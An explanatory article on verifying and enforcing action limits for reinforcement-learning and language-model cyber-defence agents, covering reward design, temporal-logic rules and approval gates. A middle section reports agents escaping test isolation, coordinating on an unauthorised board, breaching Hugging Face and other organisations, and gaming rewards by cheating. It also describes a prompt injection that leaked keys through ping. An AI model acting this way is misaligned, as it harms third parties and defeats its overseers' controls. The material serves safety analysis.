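# Formal verification and enforced action limits for reinforcement-learning and agentic security systems

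## What are learned security policies, and what does it mean to verify them?

A learned security policy is a rule, worked out by a machine-learning system from data or practice, for choosing defensive actions on a computer network. Older software follows a rule that an engineer wrote. The actions include cutting a computer off from the network, ending a process, disabling an account, and restoring a machine from backup. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is what maps a system's observations to its actions. Security staff also use the word for a written statement of what people and software may do, which can be called a "rule set" to avoid confusion.

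The learned rule comes from training rather than from a programmer, so people can't just read it to find out whether it will ever shut down the wrong machine. One remedy is formal verification, a mathematical proof that every behaviour of a stated model satisfies a stated property, called the specification. The other is an enforced action limit, which sets what the system may do by itself and includes a mechanism that keeps it within that limit.

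Autonomous cyber defence is the field that most needs these remedies. In a joint 2023 report, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute defined it as systems that harden networks, detect threats, respond to intrusions and recover from them "without direct human tasking". Under their definition, such a system acts only inside its own organisation's network and within bounds the organisation has authorised.

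Two kinds of system could do this work, and one is much closer to practical use than the other. The first uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. CSET found no autonomous cyber defence in operation in 2023, and Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, still knew of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. The automatic responses that companies use are mostly playbooks, which are fixed scripts that run when a known signature appears.

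The second kind is a language model that calls software tools, and vendors already sell it. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) reports that Google's agent has investigated over 5 million alerts, by the company's own count. Automated containment was still in preview in June 2026, and Google pairs it with fixed playbooks. ServiceNow's *EDR AI agent* (2026) has two tools, one that fetches details of a host and one that isolates it. The company lists the agent under operational technology, the computers that run physical processes such as power and manufacturing.

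### A defender trained in a simulator

Researchers train defenders in simulators because they cannot train them against live intrusions on a working network. The best-known simulator is CybORG, from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, which is used to run public contests called the CAGE challenges. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman et al., 2023) describes the second contest, CAGE 2, in which one defender protects a small company network that supports a factory. The attacker starts with full control of one user's machine and must get through firewalls to reach the servers, and then the operational server that keeps the factory running. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes the network as having 13 hosts in three subnets.

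At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions. It can sleep, monitor the whole network, analyse one host, set up a decoy service, remove an intruder from a host, or restore the host from a clean copy. Remove fails once the intruder has root access (full administrative control); Restore works even then. Cutting a host off from the network, which commercial products offer, is not on the list. After each step the simulator computes the reward

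$$R = -0.1\,(h-1) - s - r - 10\,m$$

where $h$ and $s$ are the numbers of ordinary hosts and servers on which the attacker has root access, $r$ is 1 if the defender used Restore, and $m$ is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The best possible total is zero. Learning pays off by this measure: over 100 steps against an attacker that takes the shortest route, one learned ensemble lost between 11 and 12 points on average, while *Beyond CAGE* (2022) gives a loss of about 184 for a simple hand-written defender that relies on Restore.

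The formula also sets no limits on what a policy may do, because a reward can penalise an action but not forbid it. Restore, which wipes a machine, subtracts one point whichever machine it is used on. A policy that wipes the factory's operational server in the middle of a shift therefore receives the same direct penalty as one that wipes an office laptop, and if the wipe prevents a disruption that would subtract ten points, training will favour it.

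### A language model that calls tools

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of the second kind as a general-purpose model that plans and acts in a loop, with memory and access to tools. Its typical job is alert triage. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave such agents one alert at a time, four search operations on a live log database, and a lookup that matches identifiers to hosts. The agent decides what to search for and when to stop, then either escalates the alert to a human analyst or dismisses it.

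All of these tools are read-only, so the agent cannot break anything directly. Its dangerous action is dismissing an alert, because perhaps nobody will look at that alert again. Of 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack, and five common ways of organising the investigation missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of those. A redesign with a separate challenger and judge missed 3.1%, but sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The main comparison used one recorded attack scenario and GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so the absolute numbers are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

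Agents tended to treat an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. Across the five approaches, in investigations that found no records at all, agents correctly dismissed 937 harmless alerts and wrongly dismissed 211 attack alerts. An action limit could forbid dismissing an alert unless some search has returned a record. This limit is easy to state and to check from outside the model, and it would have prevented all 211 wrong dismissals. It would also have prevented the 937 correct ones, and action limits nearly always involve a trade-off of this kind.

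Other agents take actions, such as the one built in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026). It can block an internet address, kill a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user or call a prepared script. The model picks an action from this fixed list and supplies an argument, such as the address. Ordinary software then builds the command from a template, so the model never writes a command itself.

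### One mathematical frame for both

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

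A defender does not see the state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the partially observable version, which adds a set of observations and the probability $O(o \mid s, a)$ of each. In CAGE 2, according to *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), monitoring misses an infection 5 times in 100, whereas analysing a host always finds it. A clean network and an infected one can thus produce the same observation, and a policy that uses only the current observation has to treat them alike. This limits what can be proved. The rule "never restore the operational server" depends only on the action, but "never restore a clean host" also depends on whether the host is infected, which the policy may be unable to observe.

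The model must also include the attacker. CAGE 2's attackers follow fixed scripts, so their moves can go into the transition probabilities along with other chance events. If the attacker adapts to the defender, the problem becomes a two-player game, which Palmer and colleagues define separately.

In modern work the policy is a neural network, a chain of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions whose weights come from training. The networks that play CAGE 2 are tiny. By CSET's count, the largest one in the winning entry takes 62 numbers as input, passes them through 64 hidden units and produces 36 outputs, one for each action it considers, with 6,372 weights in all. It has no output for the other hundred or so actions, so it can never choose them. This is the crudest form of action limit, and inspecting the network's structure is enough to verify it.

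Language-model agents fit the same frame, at least in principle. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) models a language model's response planning as a partially observed Markov decision process, and the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports a language-model defender that matched the strongest reinforcement-learning entry in CAGE 2 without retraining. For these agents, the observation is the text so far and the action is a tool name plus its arguments, so there are far more possible actions. Palmer and colleagues give the example of a firewall rule with a source, a destination, a protocol, a port and a choice between allow and deny. With 13 hosts, two protocols and 20 ports, an agent could create 13 × 12 × 2 × 20 × 2 = 12,480 different rules.

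### What testing can establish, and what proof adds

Suppose a policy takes a forbidden action with probability $p$, independently in each run. The chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives $p \approx 3/n$, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After $n$ clean runs, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that $p$ is below about $3/n$.

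Kiely and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes for each pairing of attacker and episode length. Even if a defender had taken no forbidden action in any of them, its failure rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 30 forbidden actions a year for an organisation with 10,000 incidents a year. Lowering that upper bound to one in a million would take three million episodes without a forbidden action. CSET measured about 4 milliseconds per step for CybORG and the winning policy together, so three million episodes of 100 steps would take roughly two weeks on one machine.

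The main problem with relying on test results is the assumption that cases are independent and that future ones will resemble those tested, because attackers choose their cases. Rice and colleagues tested KEEP, one of the two reference defenders for the fourth CAGE challenge, against an attacker they had modified by hand, without an automated search for weaknesses. The modified attacker gained root access faster, kept returning to hosts it already held and spent more of its time doing damage. KEEP's average score fell from about −187 to −1,116. A clean test record against the first attacker, however many runs it covers, is therefore weak evidence of how a defender will perform against the second. Scores vary even when the attacker stays the same. Two evaluations of an identical policy on the same 100 scenarios can differ by up to 14.9 points, because the policy samples its actions at random.

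A proof shows that *every* case in a described set satisfies the property, without relying on a sample or a probability $p$. This includes cases that an attacker would pick and no tester would think of. Someone has to describe that set by writing an environment model, a mathematical account of how the network and attacker respond to actions, and the proof holds only for that model. *CybORG++* (2024) lists faults in the CAGE 2 simulator: only some kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty, and some intrusions never appeared in the defender's observations. A proof about that simulator could have been correct and still not have applied to any real network.

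### What exactly is proved

"We verified the system" can refer to any of three objects, and the claims differ a great deal in strength.

The smallest thing to verify is a single decision of the policy. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines this check using a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of unsafe outputs $Y$. The policy violates the property if some $x$ in $X$ gives an $f(x)$ in $Y$. For the CAGE 2 defender, $X$ might be all observations that show no sign of intrusion on the operational server, and $Y$ the outputs in which "restore the operational server" has the highest score. Solvers can search for a violating input or show that none exists without a model of the environment, but the result does not cover the consequences of the decision.

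Verifying the consequences of a policy's actions requires verifying the closed loop, meaning the policy and its environment together, with each action affecting the next observation. The proof must show that from every permitted starting state, the system stays out of unsafe states at every later step. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass the check at each single step and still fail this one, because small errors add up over a long run. For example, restoring one operational host may be harmless, but restoring several in succession, each before the previous one is back, could stop the factory even if each decision is permissible on its own. These proofs need a model of the environment, and the computation they require grows quickly with the number of steps.

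The third object of verification is the component that enforces the limit, rather than the learned system. In the design by Koutidis and colleagues, the model's output must pass three checks before it reaches any machine. The chosen action must be on the closed list, each argument must have the right form, and the finished command must call an approved program and contain no suspicious characters. Proving that this filter works requires no knowledge of the model's 14 billion parameters, because the proof covers every output the model could produce. The same kind of proof is possible for shields, which replace a policy's unsafe actions while it runs, and for reference monitors, which check every action before it takes effect. Such a proof does not show that the model chooses the right action from the list. For example, "Block this address" passes all three checks even when the address belongs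 to a harmless machine.

How many of the three are feasible depends on the system. A network with 6,372 weights is a plausible candidate for all three. For language models, the first two are mostly out of reach. Marzari and colleagues note that the attention mechanism in these models breaks the piecewise-linear structure that many solvers rely on, and that the models' behaviour depends on histories of varying length. Any guarantee then depends mostly on the enforcing component.

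The phrase "decision boundary" can blur these distinctions because it has two meanings. In machine learning, it is the surface in the input space where a network's output changes. If the scores for "monitor" and "restore" are $y_1(x)$ and $y_2(x)$, and no other action scores higher, the boundary between them is the set of observations $x$ with $y_1(x) = y_2(x)$. A slight change in $x$ across that surface changes the action. The surface's shape results from training and is not chosen by a person. In discussions of constrained or authorised systems, the boundary is the action limit, which people set to separate permitted actions from forbidden ones. A proof about single decisions relates the two by showing that the learned surface never leads to a forbidden action for any observation in $X$. An enforcing component instead blocks forbidden actions regardless of where the learned surface lies.

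## What goes wrong when these systems act without enforced limits?

A defensive response can do as much damage as an attack. For example, an industrial controller (a small computer that reads sensors and sets valves, motors or breakers) might keep the water level in a tank steady using level readings it gets over the network. If a security agent isolates the controller, the inlet valve stays in its last position, and the tank can overflow without an attacker touching the valve. If the tank floor is 10 m², the water is 2 m below the rim, and inflow exceeds outflow by 0.05 m³ per second, the tank overflows after 10 × 2 / 0.05 = 400 seconds, just under seven minutes.

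A controller with its own wired sensors would keep working if isolated, and the operators would lose only their view of it and their remote control. The two controllers can look alike in a list of hosts, and the command to isolate is the same for both. This scenario is plausible because ServiceNow lists its host-isolating agent under operational technology.

Let $L$ be the loss an attack would cause if nobody intervened, $D$ the loss that isolating the host causes, and $p$ the probability that the alert is genuine. If isolation stops the attack completely, it is worth doing only when $pL > D$, or $p > D/L$. For an office laptop, $D$ is perhaps an hour of someone's work, so the threshold is low. For a controller, $D$ can exceed $L$, and then leaving the host connected is better even when the intrusion is certain, so a more accurate detector does not help. Someone who knows the plant has to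 put that knowledge into the system, for example as an action limit.

On ordinary hosts, the problem is more often a low $p$. In the alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used, 225 of 1,247 came from an attack, so a system that isolated a host on every alert would be wrong about 4.5 times for each time it was right. An attacker who knew this could also fake signs of intrusion on any machine to make the system take it offline.

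### What the reward does to a trained defender

Training could teach a policy to take $D$ into account if the reward contained the right figure for every machine. In practice, designers guess these figures. Yawning Titan, an abstract network simulator, deducts 10 points when the defender isolates a node and 1 point when it restores one. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, call these values arbitrary and found no clear justification for their size.

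The researchers tested how much the choice of reward matters. Dense rewards add up many penalties at every step, while sparse rewards depend on only one or two outcomes. For each combination of reward and setting, they trained 25 policies and ran each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The settings were Yawning Titan networks of 2 to 50 nodes and MiniCAGE, a faster copy of CAGE 2 without its known bugs. Scores under different rewards are not comparable, so the researchers counted compromised hosts directly. Their count includes hosts that the attacker gained and lost within a single step, which the usual end-of-step score misses.

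In Yawning Titan, with decoys available, agents trained with the best sparse reward left an average of 2.0 nodes compromised, compared with 6.2 for the most elaborate dense reward. The results are less one-sided in MiniCAGE, which has a server worth protecting. The table gives averages per episode against the attacker that takes the shortest route.

| Reward used in training | All Restores | Restores of the operational server | Disruptions of the operational server |
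|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CAGE 2 reward (dense) | 85.58 | 11.91 | 0.03 |
| +1 while no host is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet | 66.33 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| −1 when the attacker disrupts the operational server | 28.60 | 17.17 | 4.93 |
| Both sparse rewards together | 75.18 | 7.15 | 2.56 |

Policies trained on the standard reward wiped the operational server about 12 times in 100 steps. They protected it from the attacker almost perfectly, but the wipes would have stopped a factory that depended on it.

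The reward that penalises only disruption led to the most disruptions, nearly five per episode. Bates and colleagues attribute this to disruptions becoming rarer as the defender improves, which leaves it with less to learn from.

Bates and colleagues recommend positive sparse rewards because these policies left the fewest hosts compromised (1.29 per step, against 1.41 under the standard reward) and hardly ever wiped and restored the operational server. But the attacker disrupted that server about nine times as often as under the standard reward, and in the worst 5% of results, the average number of compromised hosts was 3.11, against 2.02. An operator who cares mainly about keeping the factory running would probably still choose the positive sparse reward, because wipes and disruptions together affected the server less than once per episode, against about 12 times under the standard reward.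 The researchers suspect that more tuning would remove both drawbacks. They may be right, but they did not show it.

They also argue that sparse rewards lead policies to use costly actions sparingly without any explicit penalty. The MiniCAGE totals support this, but the Yawning Titan results support it only in part. When the attacker moved first in each step, policies trained with the positive sparse reward restored a node in all 100 steps, compared with about 81 for policies penalized for each restore. Restoring at every step on a real network would mean that some machine was always down for rebuilding.

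The figure of 86 Restores under the standard reward should also be treated with caution. Those policies lost about 0.99 points per step, or 99 per episode, mostly from the one-point penalty for using Restore. The learned ensemble in CAGE 2 that lost between 11 and 12 points over 100 steps cannot have averaged more than 12 Restores, because every other term in the reward is zero or negative. So the standard reward does not force a policy to wipe machines constantly. Bates and colleagues used default training settings without tuning, and their policies probably fell well short of the best available score, which makes the comparison between rewards less convincing. Two policies trained on the same reward function can differ sevenfold in how often they take a machine down, so the function alone is not enough to predict a policy's behaviour.

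An enforced ban on restoring the operational server would make every entry in the table's third column zero, regardless of the reward or the amount of training. But the agent could then not remove an intruder with root access from that server, because only Restore does that. Bates and colleagues did not test such a ban, so how much harm this would do is unknown.

### When conditions differ from training

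A policy can also behave well in training and badly afterwards. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of critical review common in security research), McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) trained MiniCAGE defenders that always moved before the attacker. These defenders lost 17.2 points on average, but 72.7 when the attacker moved first and nothing else changed. Real attackers do not take turns at all. Defenders trained against the shortest-route attacker lost 19.0 points against it and 104.1 against one that wanders through the whole network.

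Training defenders on both turn orders made their performance steadier, but worse than that of defenders facing the one order they had trained for. Defenders trained on both orders lost 28.4 points when the attacker moved first and 19.9 when it moved second, compared with 15.8 and 17.2 for those trained and tested on a single order.

The review mainly counts methodological faults. From 1,603 papers, McFadden and colleagues selected 66 influential ones, published between 2018 and 2025, that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 faults. Every paper had at least two, counting partial cases, and the average was 5.8. The most common fault, found in 71.2% of papers, was failing to show that training had settled on a stable policy before it ended. In 66.7%, the researchers did not properly examine how much results vary between training runs, so a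 good result might come from one lucky run.

Two of the other faults relate more directly to wrong actions. In 40 papers, the researchers treated a partly hidden system as if the policy could see all of it, or only partly accounted for what it couldn't see. In 36, they did not fully account for attackers or networks that change over time. The review also gives a hypothetical example of a badly specified reward, in which a network defender is scored only on intrusions and gets a near-perfect score by locking every account, which stops everyone from working.

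The review offers limited evidence about cyber defence because only seven of its 66 papers concern it; malware evasion and intrusion detection account for 15 each. The review excludes systems with several cooperating learners, and its percentages describe research practice, not rates of harm. Reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, so the count of faults is more likely too low than too high.

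### Language-model agents that left their tests

Language-model agents have damaged real organisations. This happened while their developers and evaluators were measuring how well models can attack, with some safeguards switched off for that purpose. None of the agents was a defender, but the cases matter here because a defensive agent uses the same kind of model and tools, and holds real privileges on the network it protects.

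The largest case began with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI meant its agents to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that from 8 to 13 July 2026 roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained root access to at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

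The attack did not improve the agents' scores. They had worked out a general way to produce flags within hours, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version did not do. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks with no legitimate solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

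Several limits were missing or failed:

- The isolation failed. It depended on a shared service for installing software, and agents got out through that service.
- OpenAI had not applied the system prompts, automatic reviewers and safety classifiers that it uses with customers.
- Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on these tests.
- The human backstop failed as well. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to the agents' activity, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

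OpenAI took the damaged service offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI did not link its own agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and agents that led one another astray. It says its usual safeguards would have helped a great deal. In a test built after the incident, the production software and system prompt cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These are the company's own figures, and it improved its monitoring already knowing about the incident. Even a hundredfold reduction would not guarantee safety. If participation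 had fallen in proportion, about seven of the 700 attackers would have remained, and a single agent was enough to start the message board.

The outside investigation also has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. They analysed about 1,300 very long transcripts using AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

Anthropic then reviewed its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The missing limit was network isolation. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) quotes the company as blaming a "configuration error". Fortune (2026) reported that the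 review covered more than 141,000 runs. If each incident was a single run, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 98% chance of finding none of them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The attempts failed and caused no harm that AISI knows of, according to its technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

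### Bad set-up or bad choice?

A configuration error explains how a model could reach a stranger's server, but not why the model then broke in. The three cases differ in how much evidence they provide about why it did.

The institute's tests are the most informative because the agents didn't need to escape to overstep. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that no agent broke out of a sandbox, and that AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and disabled the developers' safety filters. The task's scope limited whom the agents could target, but nothing enforced that limit. Only two of the seven models overstepped, so the choice of model evidently mattered, but it is hard to say how much without the number of runs for each.

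An agent whose task is to break into machines may have no reliable way to tell a real target from a fake one. AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, and the same may apply to Anthropic's three incidents. In the Hugging Face case, however, Wijk and colleagues show agents joining the attack after noting in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. Others with the same access read the same board and refused, one of them with the words "clearly unethical. We won't." Faulty isolation made both responses possible, but something in the models determined whether an agent joined or refused.

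Training had reinforced cheating. OpenAI describes an earlier agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it, and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Such cheating became more frequent over the training runs that led to the incident. As in CAGE 2, but on a larger scale, the reward measured the result but not how the agent achieved it.

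OpenAI's remedies address both causes. It is training models to stop when a task is impossible and putting several independent controls around them, because OpenAI concluded in its report that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI has also changed the default response when people are unsure. On 27 June, the default was to let the run continue. Now, after the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

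## What has to be specified before anything can be proved?

A proof about a security system has four inputs, and people have to write all four down before a solver can start:

- the system, $\pi$, which may be the learned policy or only the component that checks its actions
- the property, $\varphi$, that the system must satisfy
- the environment model, $M$, which describes how the network and the plant respond
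- the assumptions about the attacker, which amount to a set $\mathcal{A}$ of attack behaviours that the proof will cover

A successful proof then establishes

$$(\pi, M, \alpha) \models \varphi \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in \mathcal{A}$$

where $\models$ means that every possible run of the system, environment and attacker together satisfies the property. If the real network differs from $M$, or the attacker does something outside $\mathcal{A}$, the proof no longer applies.

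A factory might want to enforce the rule "never isolate a plant controller without approval in the last ten minutes". To formalise it, an engineer has to make several decisions that the sentence leaves open.

### Writing the rule in temporal logic

The usual starting point is a transition system. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the possible transitions between states, and the possible starting states. It also has atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a state, and a function that lists the true ones for each state. This is close to a Markov decision process without the probabilities and the reward. The approval rule needs only two propositions: $i$, which is true at any step where the system isolates the controller, and $a$, which is true at any step where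 an operator approves the isolation.

Linear temporal logic combines such propositions with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and adds operators for time. The main ones are $\Box$ (always), $\Diamond$ (eventually), $\bigcirc$ (at the next step) and $\mathcal{U}$ (until). The rule becomes an always-formula:

$$\Box\,(i \Rightarrow r)$$

Here $r$ means that the latest approval is at most ten minutes old. At every step, if $i$ is true, $r$ must also be true. If $i$ is false, the implication holds whether or not $r$ is true.

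These operators look forward in time, while $r$ looks back. *Maris* (2025), a system that enforces privacy rules on groups of language-model agents, uses a logic with an operator for this purpose. ONCE$[t_1,t_2]\,\phi$ is true if $\phi$ held at some point between $t_1$ and $t_2$ seconds ago. One of its example rules lets an agent send messages to patients only if there was a database query in the last 3,600 seconds. The approval rule has the same form:

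$$\Box\,(i \Rightarrow \text{ONCE}[0,600]\; a)$$

Security researchers have used timed logics since at least 2013, when *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic* presented a language based on one for security rules on Android phones.

The formula is still too permissive if the plant has several controllers, because an approval for one would permit the isolation of any other. The engineer can fix this by adding a variable, so that for every controller $x$, isolate$(x)$ requires approve$(x)$ within the last 600 seconds. Someone who knows the plant has to resolve other ambiguities, such as whether one approval covers one isolation or any number within ten minutes, and whether a firewall rule that drops all of a controller's traffic counts as isolating it.

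The firewall question is about the list of actions, and mistakes in that list have already caused leaks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes one in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for ping, which tests whether a machine is reachable. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and ping an address that contained them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. A formal rule about "isolate" would fail in the same way if the agent could cut off a controller with another command.

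### The automaton that tracks it

A checker can use a finite automaton instead of searching the whole log at each step. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads the log one step at a time. If each step lasts a minute, the state only has to record how many more minutes the latest approval remains valid.

| Current state | New approval | No approval, no isolation | No approval, isolation |
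|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes left | 10 | 0 | violation |
| $k$ minutes left ($k$ = 1 to 10) | 10 | $k-1$ | $k-1$ |
| violation | violation | violation | violation |

An approval sets the counter to 10. An isolation ten minutes later is still allowed, but one eleven minutes later leads to the violation state. That state has no exit because later events cannot undo an unapproved isolation. The automaton has 12 states with one-minute steps, or 602 with one-second steps. If each approval should cover only one isolation, the counter drops to 0 after every isolation.

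A gate can run this automaton live and refuse the command whenever the counter is at 0. A model checker, which is a program that explores every possible run of a model, can combine the automaton with the model and search for a path to the violation state. This takes far more computation, because with 20 controllers the combined model has $11^{20}$, or about $7 \times 10^{20}$, combinations of counter values, while a gate only keeps 20 small counters. If the controllers do not affect one another, checking them one at a time takes much less computation.

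### A version with a probability

"Never" may be more than a system can deliver. Some learned policies sample their actions at random, and the service that records approvals can fail. Probabilistic computation tree logic allows a bound instead. Lecture slides for PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, give the example of a message that must arrive within 10 steps with probability at least 0.95. For the approval rule, a bound could be

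$$P_{\le 0.001}\,[\,\text{true}\;\,\mathcal{U}^{\le 1440}\;\text{violation}\,]$$

A day has 1,440 minutes, so the formula requires the chance of reaching the violation state within a day to be at most one in a thousand. If the risk were the same in every minute and independent between minutes, it would have to stay below about $7 \times 10^{-7}$ per minute. A system that only just met the daily bound would still have a $1 - 0.999^{365}$, or 31%, chance of at least one unapproved isolation in a year. The probability limit means little without the period it covers, so the plant's owner has to choose both.

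A probabilistic model also needs a probability for everything that can happen, but nobody knows how likely an attacker is to choose a given move. PRISM can leave such choices open and compute $P_{\max}$, the highest probability of an unwanted outcome across all the ways those choices could be made. Requiring $P_{\max} \le 0.001$ keeps that probability at or below 0.001 even against the worst attacker the model allows.

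### Why a defender that does nothing can pass

The approval rule is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. A log can show that a system broke a safety property, because the violation occurs at a definite step, but no finite log can show that it broke a liveness property, because the good event might still come later.

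Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep visiting two offices, go to the break room at least once, and never enter the conference room while people are using it. A robot that never leaves the storage room where it starts satisfies the conference-room condition but fails the others. Likewise, a CAGE 2 defender that picks Sleep at every step takes no forbidden action, but the attacker takes over the network.

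The specification therefore needs a requirement to act, such as $\Box\,(c \Rightarrow \Diamond s)$, where $c$ means that the attacker controls a host and $s$ means that the defender has contained the intrusion. Because $\Diamond$ ("eventually") sets no time limit, an operator would want to add a deadline, for example 30 minutes. The deadline turns the requirement back into a safety property, because a violation occurs at a definite step, but a defender that does nothing now fails it.

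The duty to act and the approval rule can also conflict. If isolation is the only way to contain an intruder and nobody answers the request for 30 minutes, no system can satisfy both. The designer then has to assume that operators reply in time, waive the deadline when they refuse, or provide some other means of containment. A gate that blocks bad actions does not solve this problem, because it cannot make the policy take a good action.

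Evaluations can hide the same problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and recommends measuring the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. In one of the studies, a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found unsafe ways around the blocks, so their safe success rate was below 5% in most settings. Nobody has replicated that result, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

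### What the attacker may do

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assumes that an attacker can plant text in web pages, documents, code repositories and tool output, but has not broken into the trusted computing base. This base consists of the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the rule set and the reference monitor, all of which must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The language model is outside it, so a guarantee under these assumptions holds even if the model makes a mistake, follows a planted instruction or pursues some aim of its own.

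For the approval rule, the most important assumption is that attackers cannot produce approvals. The proposition $a$ is either true or false in the formula, but in a real plant it is a record in a ticket system or a click on a screen, and an attacker with an operator's password can create one. The agent then isolates the controller and the plant stops, even though the formula stays true at every step. Anyone who relies on the proof has to add this assumption and secure the approval system well enough to make it true.

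Liveness needs limits on the attacker too. No defender can keep a network clean against an attacker who can reinfect a host the moment it is clean, so a designer might assume a maximum speed or number of attacks. Such limits also determine whether a defender can win when the problem is solved as a game. But each limit makes the proof easier by excluding some attacks, and an excluded attack can matter a lot. When Rice and colleagues tested KEEP against a modified attacker, its losses grew sixfold.

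### Turning written rules into formal ones

Most organisations have their rules in ordinary prose. A language model is the obvious tool for translating them into a formal language, but it may get the meaning wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. These errors can be easy to miss because models usually get the syntax right.

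Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, make the translation easier by restricting what the model can write. A NOMOS rule attaches one condition to a list of tools, and the condition must come from a fixed vocabulary that a person has prepared, with 34 conditions across three customer-service domains. The process has four steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the written document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for the clauses. It does this five times, and the compiler later keeps only rules that win a majority vote.
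3. Ordinary code checks each proposed rule against the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects the defective ones.
4. The surviving rules go into a gate that allows or blocks each tool call without consulting a model.

There are two types of rule. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its condition is true, and a "precondition" blocks a call until its condition is true. They differ when information is missing. If the approval record is lost, a precondition of recent approval blocks the isolation, but a rule that forbids isolation "while the approval is out of date" allows it, because no record exists to be out of date. NOMOS therefore favours preconditions for approvals.

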